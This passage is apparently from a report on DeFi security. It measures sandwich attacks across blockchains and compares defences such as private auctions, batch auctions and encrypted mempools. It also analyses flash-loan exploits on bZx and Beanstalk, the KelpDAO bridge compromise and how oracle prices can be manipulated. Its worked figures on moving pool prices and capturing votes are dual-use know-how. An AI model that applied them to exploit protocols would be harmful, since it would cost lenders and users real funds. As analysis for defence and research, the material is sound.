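| Forwarding to upcoming block producers | Solana, Monad | Those producers | Each of them |
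| First come, first served | Tron | Everyone | That the first to send is the first to arrive |

### Auctions that pay the user

Order-flow auctions sell searchers the right to back-run a user's trade and typically pay the user 90 percent of the winning bid. To bid, searchers have to learn something about the trade, and that information could also help them front-run it.

Four services on Ethereum handle this conflict differently. Flashbots lets users choose which details searchers see. MEV Blocker shows more, but withholds the signature and slippage tolerance and mixes real trades with fake ones, so a searcher who tries to front-run may be acting on a fake trade. Blink and Merkle, which merged in 2026, show complete transactions, but only to approved searchers.

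Vinyas and Janicot sent the same 273 transactions through all four services in December 2024 and January 2025. Average waiting times ranged from 1.34 blocks (about 16 seconds) with MEV Blocker to 1.86 blocks (about 22 seconds) with Merkle. MEV Blocker paid the largest rebates, averaging 0.0035 ether per exchange trade, or about $12 at the time. Blink and Merkle, which pay refunds only to registered customers, returned nothing in the test. Trades between ether and the dollar token USDC earned no rebate from any service, because those pools are so deep that an ordinary trade leaves no price gap worth exploiting. Vinyas and Janicot both work for CoW DAO, the organisation behind MEV Blocker. Most of the differences they found in trade prices were too small to distinguish from chance.

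### The trouble with arrival order

First-come-first-served ordering does not require hiding transactions, but a transaction reaches different computers in a network at different times. Computers in Frankfurt and Tokyo may receive the same two transactions in opposite orders, and a majority vote among the network's computers does not always produce a consistent order. If three computers receive transactions A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then two received A before B, two received B before C, and two received C before A. Every possible final order therefore contradicts a majority on at least one pair.

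In *Causal Overtaking in Fair Transaction Ordering*, Feng, Wu and Liu (2026) prove a further limit on systems in which a committee combines its members' arrival records. A fair rule should put transaction B before transaction A if B's sender submitted it first, but not if the sender wrote B in response to seeing A. In their network model, both histories can produce identical arrival records, so a rule that relies only on those records must order the transactions the same way in both cases and gets one of them wrong.

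Tron's version is simpler, since each block producer orders transactions by when it receives them. A trader can then get ahead of others with a faster connection, as they could on Ethereum by paying a higher fee.

### Measuring attacks on protected trades

Heimbach and colleagues examined how well these protections worked on all six blockchains between July 2023 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an address traded in a pool, someone else then traded in the same direction, and the first address reversed its trade to within 1 percent, no more than five blocks after making it. The rules for Solana differed slightly. No transaction could count as both part of an attack and a victim.

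To exclude busy traders who produce this pattern by accident, the researchers kept only bots that passed the quarter-of-trades test described earlier and had made at least 100 apparent sandwiches, at least 60 percent of them profitable. On Ethereum, they counted only victims whose trades had never appeared in the public mempool, and only bots that specialised in such victims.

| Blockchain | Attacks | Bots | Net profit | Likely point of exposure |
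|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $345.2 million | Validators, later trading applications |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $643,000 | The arrival-order rule |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $255,000 | Order-flow auctions |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,400 | Submission servers and predictable trades |
| Arbitrum | 0 | 0 | | |
| Monad | 0 | 0 | | |

The attackers kept over $346 million after fees, more than 99 percent of it on Solana. Discarded blocks also exposed private trades on Ethereum, because a block's contents become public even when the network drops it. This led to another 2,576 attacks, which are not in the table.

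On Ethereum, no builder's blocks contained clearly more than their share of the attacks, although builders were the obvious suspects. About 63 percent of the victims' trades appeared in the records of at least one order-flow auction, where searchers could have seen them, but this does not prove that the attacker found them there. The auction records are incomplete, and those for Blink begin only in August 2025. Similar code and shared funding suggest that one operator ran all seven bots.

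Heimbach and colleagues warn that wallets may send one trade through several services, whose partial disclosures can reveal more together than each does alone. They ruled out any profitable back-run in the pools they covered for 62 percent of the victims they could test. Showing such a trade to searchers exposes the user with no prospect of a rebate, so they suggest that auctions withhold these trades.

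On Tron, attacks were spread almost evenly across block producers, so it is unlikely that a few producers were breaking the rule. The researchers think faster connections are the more plausible explanation, but they cannot confirm this with their data. Tron has said that its ordering blocks about 98 percent of front-running and that the remaining bots mostly fail, but the twelve bots in the study succeeded 74 to 96 percent of the time. The researchers could detect only cases in which a bot got ahead of its victim, so they cannot tell how many other attempts the rule stopped.

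One bot on Base was active for 16 days in August 2023, at the same time as a documented leak of pending transactions from servers that handle users' submissions. The other three bots probably relied mostly on prediction. In the clearest case, three wallets bought a new token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times, so a bot could anticipate the next purchase without seeing it. These victims seem to have belonged to an automated token-launching operation and were probably not ordinary traders.

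Arbitrum and Monad had no persistent attacker, even though Arbitrum's design resembles Base's and Monad's resembles Solana's. Monad had been running for only seven months, and Heimbach works at Category Labs, which develops Monad's software. According to the study, attack counts reflect only what attackers have done so far, not everything they could do.

### How exposure moved on Solana

Until March 2024, the company Jito, whose software many Solana validators ran, held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds and let searchers see them. This amounted to a public mempool for part of the network. Attacks reached about 125,000 a day before Jito closed the service, citing harm to users. The Solana Foundation and two staking pools, Marinade and JitoSOL, later withdrew support from validators they accused of facilitating sandwich attacks.

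| Period beginning | Event | Attacks per day | Share in blocks of validators with unusually many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Jito's service open | 9,000 | 50% |
| March 2024 | Jito closes it | 28,000 | 7% |
| June 2024 | Solana Foundation removes validators | 46,000 | 16% |
| February 2025 | Marinade excludes validators | 26,000 | 9% |
| October 2025 | JitoSOL excludes validators | 20,000 | 2% |

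These measures appear to have reduced the role of particular validators, but they did not end the attacks. In the last period, 96 percent of sandwiches spanned more than one block, and victims were concentrated among the users of a few trading applications. Users of one of these, Axiom, made up 41 percent of victims in the second quarter of 2025. From then on, their share of victims was at least 13 times their share of trades. That ratio falls by about half if only attacks with a single victim are counted, because a bystander's trade can also land inside a sandwich. Axiom's users may trade more often in small pools, which are attractive targets, so the figures do not prove that the application leaked anything.

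Axiom had put a "don't front-run" flag on 98.5 percent of its users' transactions that were attacked after the flag was introduced. The flag works only within bundles, which are groups of transactions that searchers submit together through Jito. Most of the attacks seem to have used other channels, so users could choose a setting labelled as protection and still be unprotected against them.

### What victims do next

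Mancino and Rezzoli studied whether people on Ethereum switch to private submission after an attack. Of the users they followed, 13,473 (37.2 percent) used a private channel for the first time within 60 days of their first attack in the public mempool. The share rose to over 54 percent among those attacked seven times. Users who switched had lost about as much as users who did not switch, so the size of the loss does not explain the decision.

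Mancino and Rezzoli attribute the rise to learning, which is plausible. But they followed only victims, and private submission was becoming more common in general during the study. Some victims would probably have switched without being attacked, perhaps because their wallet changed its default. Users whom bots attacked repeatedly also tended to make more transactions, which gave them more chances to use a private channel.

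For November and December 2024, the same study reports 2,932 sandwich attacks on private trades, which cost victims about $409,000 and earned attackers about $294,000 in profit. One bot made nearly two-thirds of the attacks. Heimbach and colleagues find substantially fewer private attacks in those months and attribute part of the difference to outages in the mempool archive that Mancino and Rezzoli used. Public transactions missing from the archive look private. Mancino and Rezzoli call their estimates lower bounds, but this error would make their count of private attacks too high.

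The two studies also count different attackers. Heimbach and colleagues exclude bots that mainly attack public trades and only occasionally attack private ones. Without this exclusion, they would have counted 31 bots on Ethereum instead of seven.

Even if every one of the 2,932 attacks is genuine, private submission was still much safer. By Mancino and Rezzoli's counts, roughly 1 in 30 public exchange trades was sandwiched, compared with 1 in 2,800 private ones. This comparison probably makes private channels look safer than they are, because professional traders use them heavily and know how to set tight limits, but the gap is very large.

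### Why hidden queues on rollups did better

Gogol and colleagues had more reassuring findings on rollups. They searched five of them, including Base and Arbitrum, for sandwich patterns between January and September 2025 and found 54,527 candidates. About 95 percent failed basic economic checks. A real attacker would make its two trades similar in size and adjust them to the victim's trade, but in these cases the sizes were only weakly related. The median candidate lost between $0.44 and $2.23 after fees, depending on the rollup.

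The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of placing trades around an order that the attacker cannot see. On Ethereum, a searcher can submit a bundle of transactions that execute in the intended order or not at all. The rollups offered no such guarantee, and the researchers estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that all three transactions would land in the right order in one block. Most trades were also too small to justify the risk.

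This is consistent with the attacks that Heimbach and colleagues found. Gogol and colleagues looked only for sandwiches within a single block. Of the three bursts on Base, only one fell within their nine-month study period, and its attacks spanned more than one block. Even counting all three bursts, the attacks on Base were few and earned very little.

Rollups probably differ from Ethereum and Solana because fewer parties see each trade. A rollup's sequencer need not show its queue to anyone, whereas an auction shows trades to searchers and Solana sends them to a changing set of validators. The rollups' record is therefore evidence about hidden queues whose operators did not exploit them, and it does not show that an operator could not. Gogol and colleagues expect that sandwiches could return if rollups adopt order-flow auctions or attract larger trades. Heimbach and colleagues report that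 such auctions have already begun operating on Base and Arbitrum.

### Commit first, reveal later

Other designs change the rules so that seeing a trade is less useful. In a commit-and-reveal scheme, the user first sends a hash, a short code computed from the message and the user's address. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the message. Once the blockchain has recorded the code, the user sends the message, and the contract accepts it only if it matches the code. Someone who copies the revealed message is too late, because they didn't commit to it earlier.

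Canidio and Danos (2023), in *Commitment Against Front-Running Attacks*, analyse a commitment scheme as a game. Their example is a contract that gives a prize to the first person to answer a question. Without the scheme, an attacker can copy an answer from the mempool and pay a higher fee f to get ahead. If this succeeds with probability q and the prize is worth P, the attack is profitable whenever qP > f. With the scheme, the attacker must guess the answer and pay for a commitment before seeing anyone else's answer.

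Suppose the prize is $1,000, the higher fee is $10 and the attacker gets ahead 80 percent of the time. Copying the answer earns $790 on average. If there are 1,000 equally likely answers, a blind guess is worth only 79 cents, less than the $2 cost of a commitment. With only ten plausible answers, a guess is worth $79 and the attack is profitable again. The scheme therefore works best against attackers who know nothing about the answer until they see their victim's. Two people who find the answer independently can still both commit and then compete to be first, as they could before.

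The Ethereum Name Service, which registers names for blockchain addresses, uses a similar scheme to stop people from grabbing a name that someone else is about to register. The scheme requires a second message and a delay. The delay hardly matters when registering a name, but a trader's price may move in the meantime. Trades in popular tokens are also easier to guess than the answer to a puzzle, and Canidio and Danos's scheme lets users abandon a commitment without penalty. An earlier design, submarine commitments, penalises users who do not follow through, which makes guessing more expensive but also punishes honest users who change their minds.

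### One price for everyone in a batch

A batch auction collects orders over a short period and executes them together at one price, so their sequence within the batch no longer matters. Suppose the earlier pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, and one person wants to buy 10 ether while another wants to sell 4.

| | Buyer pays for 10 ether | Seller receives for 4 ether |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer goes first | $22,222 | $9,456 |
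| Seller goes first | $20,458 | $7,692 |
| Both in one batch | $21,277 | $8,511 |

In the batch, the buyer gets 4 ether from the seller and buys only the remaining 6 from the pool, for $12,766. Both trade at the resulting price of $2,128 per ether. An attacker who bought and sold the same amount in this batch would pay and receive the same price, and so gain nothing.

Batching makes traders wait for the batch to close and complicates settlement, because someone must match the orders, find the price and trade any remainder with outside pools. CoW Protocol, an exchange built around batching, has competing firms called solvers do this work, so users depend on that competition and on the rules for judging it. Batching also does not protect against someone who buys before the batch and sells into it, and the trade with the outside pool may itself need protection from front-runners.

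In *A²MM*, Zhou, Qin and Gervais (2021) propose an exchange that splits each trade among several pools and carries out any remaining arbitrage itself within the user's transaction. The user collects the profit that a bot would otherwise take, and the smaller trades in each pool are less attractive to sandwich. This requires more computation per trade, but in their tests with two exchanges the extra income more than covered the cost on average.

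### Encrypted mempools

*On the limits of encrypted mempools*, by Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach, describes an encrypted mempool as one where users broadcast transactions that nobody can read until the network has fixed their order. Many designs split the decryption key among a committee. *Threshold Encrypted Mempools with mev-commit Preconfirmations* describes one in which a set number of members must cooperate to decrypt anything. If 67 of 100 must cooperate, it would take 67 dishonest members to read a transaction early. A high threshold also makes the system easier to stall, since in this example 34 absent members could prevent decryption.

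Decryption can be fast. A 2026 survey of blockchain designs, *SoK*, cites a test in which producing the key for a block with 100 key holders took 147 milliseconds on average, though the test covered only the cryptography, not a working blockchain. Another 2026 survey, also titled *SoK*, describes how newer schemes have reduced the communication that committees need.

Encryption also hides a transaction from the builder that has to include it. The builder cannot check whether the sender can pay or whether the transaction will work, so *Themis Consensus Extension v1* (2026) requires a fixed charge even if the transaction fails. A builder can also refuse all encrypted transactions without knowing what they contain. Networks can respond by making builders put up deposits that they lose if they break a promise to include a transaction, or by writing the obligation into the blockchain's rules.

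In a discussion of the proposal *Universal Enshrined Encrypted Mempool EIP*, one participant compares trusting a key provider with the trust users already place in private mempools not to sandwich them. A committee at least spreads that trust among its members, because a single dishonest member cannot read the trades.

Secrecy can also help an attacker, because arbitrageurs who cannot see a trade are slower to correct the price it distorts. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) studies this for perpetual futures, which are contracts without an end date whose holders make regular payments to each other based on market prices. If someone distorts the price that determines a payment, encryption may delay arbitrageurs in correcting it. Whether privacy helps or hurts depends on how much time they have between decryption and the payment. In *Encrypt The Mempool!*, a commenter on two draft Ethereum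 proposals raises a related concern that losing useful back-running could send users back to private channels.

Heimbach and colleagues discuss an alternative in which searchers' programs examine complete trades inside isolated hardware that restricts what the programs can send out. This still allows back-running and rebates, but users must trust the hardware. Neither approach protects a trade that leaks from a wallet or trading application before it is encrypted or reaches the hardware, and neither makes someone who trades on a fixed schedule less predictable.

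## Combining protocols in one transaction: flash loans and borrowed votes

A front-runner needs someone else's pending trade, but other attackers need only the protocols, which they combine in ways the developers did not foresee. Hiding transactions does not stop these attacks, because the victims may not have sent a transaction that day.

### Why developers want protocols to combine

Composability lets developers build new services from existing contracts without asking anyone's permission. *Clockwork Finance* (Babel, Daian and colleagues, 2021) describes composability as a key goal of DeFi, meaning that financial instruments should work together without human intervention or complex cooperation among their issuers.

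The same openness means that no developer can list all the situations in which others will use a contract. Someone may publish a new contract years later that changes what people can do with the old one. Even with existing contracts, a block producer can arrange ten pending transactions in about 3.6 million orders, before adding any of its own. A developer can therefore test a contract against every contract that exists at launch and still miss a combination that causes a loss.

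### Lending without collateral

In a flash loan, the lender's contract sends the money, the borrower uses it in other contracts, and the lender's contract then checks that the money has come back with the fee. If it has not, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes effect. The lender therefore doesn't need to know who the borrower is or what they plan to do. The lender could lose money only through a flaw in its own contract or in the blockchain.

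Suppose a trader borrows $1 million for a fee of $900, or 0.09 percent, the rate the lending service Aave charged in 2020. If the trader makes $5,000 with the money, $4,100 remains after repayment. If the trader makes only $500 and has no other funds to cover the fee, the transaction fails, and the trader pays only the network's charge for the attempt.

In *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) counted 5,616 flash loans from Aave between January and September 2020. Borrowers used most of them for arbitrage or liquidation. On 31 July, for example, an arbitrageur borrowed 2.048 million USDC, exchanged it for the dollar token Dai in one pool and back in another, and kept $16,182 after repaying the loan. By September, Aave had more than $1 billion available for such loans.

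Some protocols had implicitly relied on attackers needing wealth to move a pool's price, as the bettor in Bartoletti and colleagues' example did. Flash loans also removed that safeguard. In the earlier pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, doubling the price of ether takes a purchase of about $83,000. Someone who can borrow that sum and reverse the purchase within one transaction gets nearly all of it back, paying about $350 in trading fees and $75 for the loan.

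Qin and colleagues write that flash loans "democratize the attack" but decline to call the loans themselves malicious or benign. They suggest two signs of an attack: the borrower profits from a distortion created in the same transaction, and other participants bear the loss. The arbitrage on 31 July lacks the first sign, because the price gap existed before the transaction.

### Two attacks on bZx

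In February 2020, one or two attackers used flash loans in two attacks on bZx, a service for trading with borrowed money. Lenders deposited funds in a shared pool, and traders put up part of the cost of a position and borrowed the rest from it.

On 15 February, a trader borrowed 10,000 ether, worth about $2.6 million, from the service dYdX. The trader used part of it as collateral at Compound to borrow 112 WBTC, a token that tracks the price of bitcoin. The trader put another 1,300 ether into a position on bZx that required exchanging 5,638 ether, most of it from bZx's lenders, for WBTC. bZx's contracts sent the order to a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818 ether and 77 WBTC. An order twice the size of the pool's reserve of one token buys about two-thirds of its reserve of the other, so bZx received 51 WBTC at about 110 ether each, up from under 37 before the trade. The trader then sold the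 WBTC borrowed from Compound into the same pool at the inflated price.

The trader repaid dYdX at once, spent two days buying back the WBTC owed to Compound, and made a profit of 1,194 ether, which Qin and colleagues value at about $350,000. bZx's lenders lost 2,331 ether, almost twice the trader's profit. Arbitrageurs could earn much of the difference, roughly 1,050 ether, by bringing Uniswap's price back in line with other markets.

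The second attack, on 18 February, used a flash loan of 7,500 ether from bZx itself. The attacker bought sUSD, a token meant to be worth a dollar, on Uniswap and Kyber. bZx used the prices on these two exchanges to value sUSD as collateral. The purchases cut the price of an ether there from 268 sUSD to 108, so bZx valued each sUSD at two and a half times its normal price. The attacker deposited 1.1 million sUSD, most of it bought elsewhere at the normal price, and borrowed 6,799 ether. At the normal price, bZx would have lent only about 2,730 ether against the same deposit. The attacker made 2,381 ether (about $635,000) in a single transaction that cost $119 to send, and the lenders lost around 2,700 ether.

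| Date | Where two protocols met | What the design relied on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | dYdX lends to the trader | Repayment in the same transaction | Repaid |
| 15 February | Compound lends to the trader | Collateral worth more than the loan | Repaid |
| 15 February | bZx trades on Uniswap | A price close to the market's | bZx paid three times the earlier price |
| 18 February | bZx reads prices from Uniswap and Kyber | Prices close to the market's | bZx lent far too much |

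Each attack used several protocols, but only bZx's lenders lost money. Uniswap's formula does not guarantee a good price for an order larger than its pool.

The first attack was not purely economic, because correct code would have prevented it. bZx's contracts included a check that should have rejected a position worth less than its debt, but the code did not apply it properly. Babel and colleagues point out that the attack can also be blamed on the design, because a contract cannot check in the middle of a transaction whether an exchange's price matches the wider market. An insurance claim depended on this distinction, since Nexus Mutual covered bZx's users against failures in the code but not in the design. After some debate it paid, reasoning that a coding error had let the attacker bypass a check the developers intended. The second attack was more clearly economic, since flawless code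 that read the same two prices would have made the same loan.

Flash loans soon appeared in much larger attacks. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists seven between October 2020 and April 2022, with combined losses of $647 million. The total includes attacks that used flash loans to get more out of ordinary coding errors, as well as attacks that exploited how protocols combine. In the last attack listed, the borrowed tokens carried voting rights.

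### The vote at Beanstalk

Many protocols let holders of a governance token vote on changes to the code and on how to use shared funds. Such a group of voters is called a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). As with shareholder votes, the reasoning is that people with a large stake will not vote to destroy its value.

Beanstalk issued Bean, a token meant to stay worth one dollar and backed by credit instead of collateral. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets received Stalk, which gave them votes. An emergency rule let holders of two-thirds of all Stalk immediately carry out a proposal that was at least 24 hours old.

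On 16 April 2022, someone submitted two proposals to the Beanstalk protocol that appeared to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. Just over a day later, in a single transaction, the same person took out flash loans of about $1 billion, converted the money into assets that Beanstalk accepted, and deposited them. The deposits gave the attacker at least 67 percent of the votes, or close to 80 percent by some accounts. The attacker used those votes to approve a proposal that handed over the protocol's assets, then repaid the loans.

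Most reports put the loss at $182 million. At a Beanstalk town hall that day, the developers explained that this total included Beans, which had lost their value once the attacker emptied the pools supporting their price. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) values the other stolen assets at about $77 million. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues estimate the attacker's profit at around $76 million in their survey of attacks on DAOs, also titled *SoK* (2024).

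The emergency rule counted the Stalk each person held at the moment of the vote. For a few seconds, the majority holder was someone who would lose nothing if Beanstalk collapsed a minute later. That person's tokens counted the same as those of a depositor who had been there for months, because a token count doesn't show how long anyone has held the tokens or intends to keep them.

Babel and colleagues modelled a similar vote, decided by simple majority. If supporters have staked y tokens, opponents have staked z, and flash lenders can supply x, a borrower can pass the proposal whenever

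x > z − y

With 30 million tokens in favour and 50 million against, anyone who can borrow more than 20 million can decide the result. A two-thirds threshold like Beanstalk's requires an attacker to borrow twice what everyone else has deposited, but a large enough lender can still supply it. Whether the attack is possible depends on how much the attacker can borrow, which the voters do not control. Beanstalk's developers said the attacker could obtain so much Stalk because liquidity in the relevant pools had increased dramatically in the week before the attack. The same voting rule may therefore have been much safer a week earlier.

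Users had warned of this risk. According to The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million*, one wrote in February 2022 that the rules did not account for flash loan governance attacks. The developers' account replied that such manipulation was not a concern until Stalk was "liquid". But an attacker could easily borrow the assets that earned Stalk, and so did not need to buy or borrow Stalk.

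A related weakness affected ApeCoin, a token that its issuers gave away in 2022 to owners of certain digital collectibles. The contract checked only who held a collectible at the time of the claim. Someone used a flash loan to take other people's collectibles out of a shared vault, claimed the tokens, put the collectibles back and gained about $1.1 million.

### How the KelpDAO loss reached Aave

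Problems can also spread between protocols without a flash loan. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents a claim on ether deposited to earn rewards. To make rsETH usable on other blockchains, a bridge locked tokens in a contract on Ethereum and issued matching copies elsewhere. The contract released the locked tokens when it received a message that someone had given up the copies. A single verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, approved these messages.

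On 18 April 2026, the contract released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, for a transfer that had never taken place. The attacker had compromised people and computers, not used an economic exploit. LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to 6 March, when the attacker deceived one of the company's developers, obtained session keys and entered its cloud systems. The attacker later altered servers there so that they gave the verifier false information. Security firms attribute the attack to a North Korean group. Runtime Verification, a company that checks smart contracts, notes that the contract that released the tokens worked exactly as designed.

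In the second stage, the attacker used Aave, which accepted rsETH as collateral. According to index.vn, the attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH there and borrowed about $190 million in tokens that represent ether before Aave froze the markets. Aave had lent these tokens against rsETH whose backing was now in doubt. *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), by LlamaRisk, a firm that advises Aave on risk, states that Aave's contracts were never compromised and that lending and liquidation worked as designed.

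The report estimated Aave's bad debt, meaning loans that collateral no longer covered, at between $123.7 million and $230.1 million. The lower figure would apply if KelpDAO spread the loss over all rsETH holders, who would each lose about 15 percent. The upper figure exceeds what the attacker borrowed, presumably because other borrowers had also pledged rsETH.

The damage then reached people who had never owned rsETH. Borrowers had taken all the available ether in some of Aave's markets, so lenders could not withdraw theirs. When withdrawals became possible again, each lender had a reason to withdraw before the others. Suppose lenders have $1,000 in a market with $100 of bad debt. If they share the loss proportionally, each loses 10 percent. If some lenders withdraw half the money before the loss is divided, those who remain lose 20 percent. A commenter on LlamaRisk's report pointed out that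 professional users can run bots that withdraw as soon as someone repays a loan, while ordinary lenders cannot.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the attack, announced "zero contagion to any other cross-chain assets or applications". That may be true of other tokens that used the company's messaging system, but not of Aave. A proposal to Aave's voters on Goverland (2026) names three outsiders, Lido, EtherFi and Ethena, among the early contributors to a fund for restoring rsETH.

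The companies disagreed about who should have prevented the first stage. LayerZero initially blamed KelpDAO for relying on one verifier. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero supplied this arrangement as the default, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). LayerZero later said it had made a mistake by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, and admitted that it had not monitored what the verifier was securing. Aave's lenders depended on an arrangement that neither company had taken full responsibility for, and most of them had probably never heard of it.

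### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

Engineers often assume that a system made of safe parts is safe. Babel and colleagues give a formal definition that shows when this fails for financial contracts. Let MEV(P, s) be the most that a block producer P could extract when the blockchain is in state s, and let s′ be the state after someone adds a new contract. The new contract is ε-composable if

MEV(P, s′) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(P, s)

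With ε = 0, the new contract gives P nothing more to extract. With ε = 0.1, it may add up to 10 percent.

Their main example is a contract that takes a bet of 100 ether and pays out double if a certain pool holds more ether than tokens at some point before a deadline. Suppose the pool holds 100 ether and 200 tokens. By the constant-product rule, someone must add about 41 ether to make the two reserves equal. P can therefore force a win if P has the stake and can direct another 50 ether into the pool, including other people's pending orders, but not if P can direct only another 30. The contracts are the same in both cases, so whether they are safe together depends on how much money P can direct into the pool, and a new flash lender can quickly make a safe pair unsafe.

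Babel and colleagues found secure combinations of contracts "surprisingly uncommon", especially where one contract takes its price from another. They also considered a hypothetical case in which MakerDAO, the lending service that issues Dai, took its prices from Uniswap. In the 20 blocks with the largest liquidations, a block producer would have been able to extract $542,827 in total by reordering trades and liquidating loans.

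The definition's drawback is that it counts all extra profit, even when nobody is harmed. Two identical pools with different prices fail the test, because trading between them earns an ordinary arbitrage profit. Bartoletti and colleagues' test measures a contract's own losses, which is closer to what its users care about. Neither test can cover a contract that nobody has written yet. Babel and colleagues' software also could not search every possible transaction, so they had to limit it to attacks built from transaction types that its user specifies. They warn developers that the security of their contracts "may in fact be out of their hands".

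### Delays before a vote counts

Beanstalk already had a 24-hour delay between a proposal and its execution, but votes counted as soon as the attacker deposited the money. Many DAOs instead record everyone's balance at a fixed moment after a proposal appears and before voting begins. Tokens acquired after that moment carry no vote on the proposal, and a flash loan cannot be taken out earlier and held until then, because it must be repaid within a single transaction.

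This slows a DAO's response when it needs an urgent repair, the situation Beanstalk's emergency rule was meant for. A waiting period before execution also helps only if someone understands the proposal. Beanstalk's developers had noticed both proposals and judged them odd but harmless, although the security firm Halborn writes that the malicious one apparently went unnoticed.

A voter with a recorded balance may still have no lasting interest in the protocol, because an attacker can borrow tokens for a few days against collateral, or buy them and sell them after voting. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how someone spent ten hours in November 2023 buying the voting tokens of Indexed Finance, a little-used service for managing portfolios. The buyer proposed to take control of its remaining funds, voted, and sold the tokens before the vote closed. Other users narrowly defeated the proposal.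 Six days later, a second attacker bought more tokens and tried again, giving up only in return for about $10,000. By then the community was close to passing its own proposal, which would have put the funds permanently out of everyone's reach.

*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes making voting power depend partly on how long people have held their tokens. The exchange Curve already gives more votes to people who lock their tokens for longer. These rules measure commitment better than a simple token count, but they give newcomers less say, and locking prevents voters from selling when conditions change. Feichtinger and colleagues also mention letting a small group veto proposals, which requires users to trust that group.

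### Limits within one block

A protocol can prevent users from depositing money and using it to vote or borrow within the same block, which makes flash loans useless for either purpose.

With the limit, attackers again need their own capital, but it does not stop those who have enough. The first attack on bZx required about $2.6 million, which a trading firm could have supplied from its own funds. Such a firm would have faced more risk if it had to spread its trades over several blocks, because other traders could have acted in between.

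Honest users face the same risk. A borrower can use a flash loan to swap one kind of collateral for another in one transaction, but otherwise needs spare money to repay the old debt first. Qin and colleagues estimated how much splitting a trade would cost arbitrageurs by simulating trades whose two halves were up to 5,000 transactions apart. At that distance, the average profit fell by $123 in a market for Dai and ether, but by less than $2 in another. Individual results varied so widely that the averages are a poor guide to any single trade.

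### Isolated markets

A lending service can also keep each risky token in a separate market. People who lend there accept that token's risk and may earn more interest in return, while lenders in other markets do not share the losses. If Aave had isolated rsETH this way, the attacker could have borrowed only from people who had chosen to accept it as collateral.

Aave has since considered a step in this direction. Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, the main market of Aave's third version held $1.33 billion of collateral, with $1.03 billion of debt, in assets that LlamaRisk proposed to freeze. These assets include rsETH and several other tokens that depend on bridges or other protocols. The plan would limit the main market to established assets and move the others towards Aave's fourth version.

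Some issuers objected. The founder of StakeWise asked for a separate vote on its token osETH, which secured $256.6 million of debt, as EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) reports. Rocket Pool asked Aave to take its token rETH out of the plan and review it separately. People hold such tokens partly because they can borrow against them without selling, so an issuer loses customers if a large lender stops accepting its token. Separate markets also divide the available money into smaller pools. Borrowers may have less to borrow at a given rate, and a single large withdrawal can leave a pool's remaining lenders unable to withdraw until borrowers repay.

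## Manipulating the prices that contracts rely on

Keeping a risky token in its own market limits who loses money when a loan against it fails, but the lending contract still needs an accurate price for the token. If its oracle supplies a wrong price, the contract may lend against nearly worthless collateral or seize collateral that was worth enough to cover the loan.

*A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025) models attacks that raise or lower a token's price. An attacker can raise the price, borrow more against the token than it is worth, and never repay, which leaves the lenders with the shortfall. An attacker can also lower the price until someone else's loan appears to lack enough collateral, then liquidate the loan and take the collateral at a discount.

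### Where a contract can get its prices

The simplest oracle reads the current price in one automated market maker. Each trade changes that price immediately, so an attacker can distort it and borrow against collateral valued at the distorted price within a single transaction, as in the second attack on bZx.

An oracle can instead average a pool's price over a period such as half an hour, which is 150 blocks on Ethereum. An attacker who distorts the price in only one of those blocks must push it to 151 times its normal level to double the average. In the earlier pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, the attacker would have to spend about $2.3 million instead of $83,000. Alternatively, the attacker could keep the price doubled for the full half hour while arbitrageurs sell into the pool.

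Manipulating a price is more expensive when the manipulation has to last longer, but it is still possible. Werner and colleagues' *SoK* describes an attack on the lending service Inverse Finance. The attacker raised the price of the service's token on the exchange Sushiswap and borrowed against the token one block later, before arbitrage bots could correct the price.

Other oracles collect reports from outside the blockchain. *Decentralized Finance* (2023) points out that if one company controls all the updates, its failure or dishonesty is enough to produce a false price. Many oracles therefore combine several sources. The median, or middle value, of those sources is harder to manipulate than the mean. If five exchanges quote a token at $1 and someone pushes one quote to $6, the mean doubles to $2 but the median stays at $1. An attacker has to move three of the five quotes to change the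 median substantially.

This works well for an asset like ether, which trades heavily in many places. A small token may trade on only a few exchanges, with few orders on any of them, so one determined buyer can move the price on all of them. Outside reports also need someone to collect, sign and deliver them, and attackers can target the computers and keys used to do this.

### What it costs to move a price

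*Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (2026) defines the cost of manipulation at level r as the smallest loss an attacker must accept to make the reported price at least r times too high or too low. For an upward move in a single constant-product pool without fees, this is easy to calculate. If the pool holds y dollars, the attacker pays in y(√r − 1) and receives ether worth y(1 − 1/√r) at the true price. The difference is the cost:

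Cost(r) = y × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

For the pool with 200,000 dollar tokens, the formula gives these amounts:

| Reported price divided by true price | Paid into the pool | True value of the ether received | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $9,762 | $9,307 | $454 |
| 1.5 | $44,949 | $36,701 | $8,248 |
| 2 | $82,843 | $58,579 | $24,264 |
| 10 | $432,456 | $136,754 | $295,701 |

The calculation assumes that the attacker cannot sell the ether back to the pool before arbitrageurs correct the price. If the lender reads the pool's current price, the attacker can reverse the purchase in the same transaction, paying only the roughly $425 in trading and loan fees from the earlier example.

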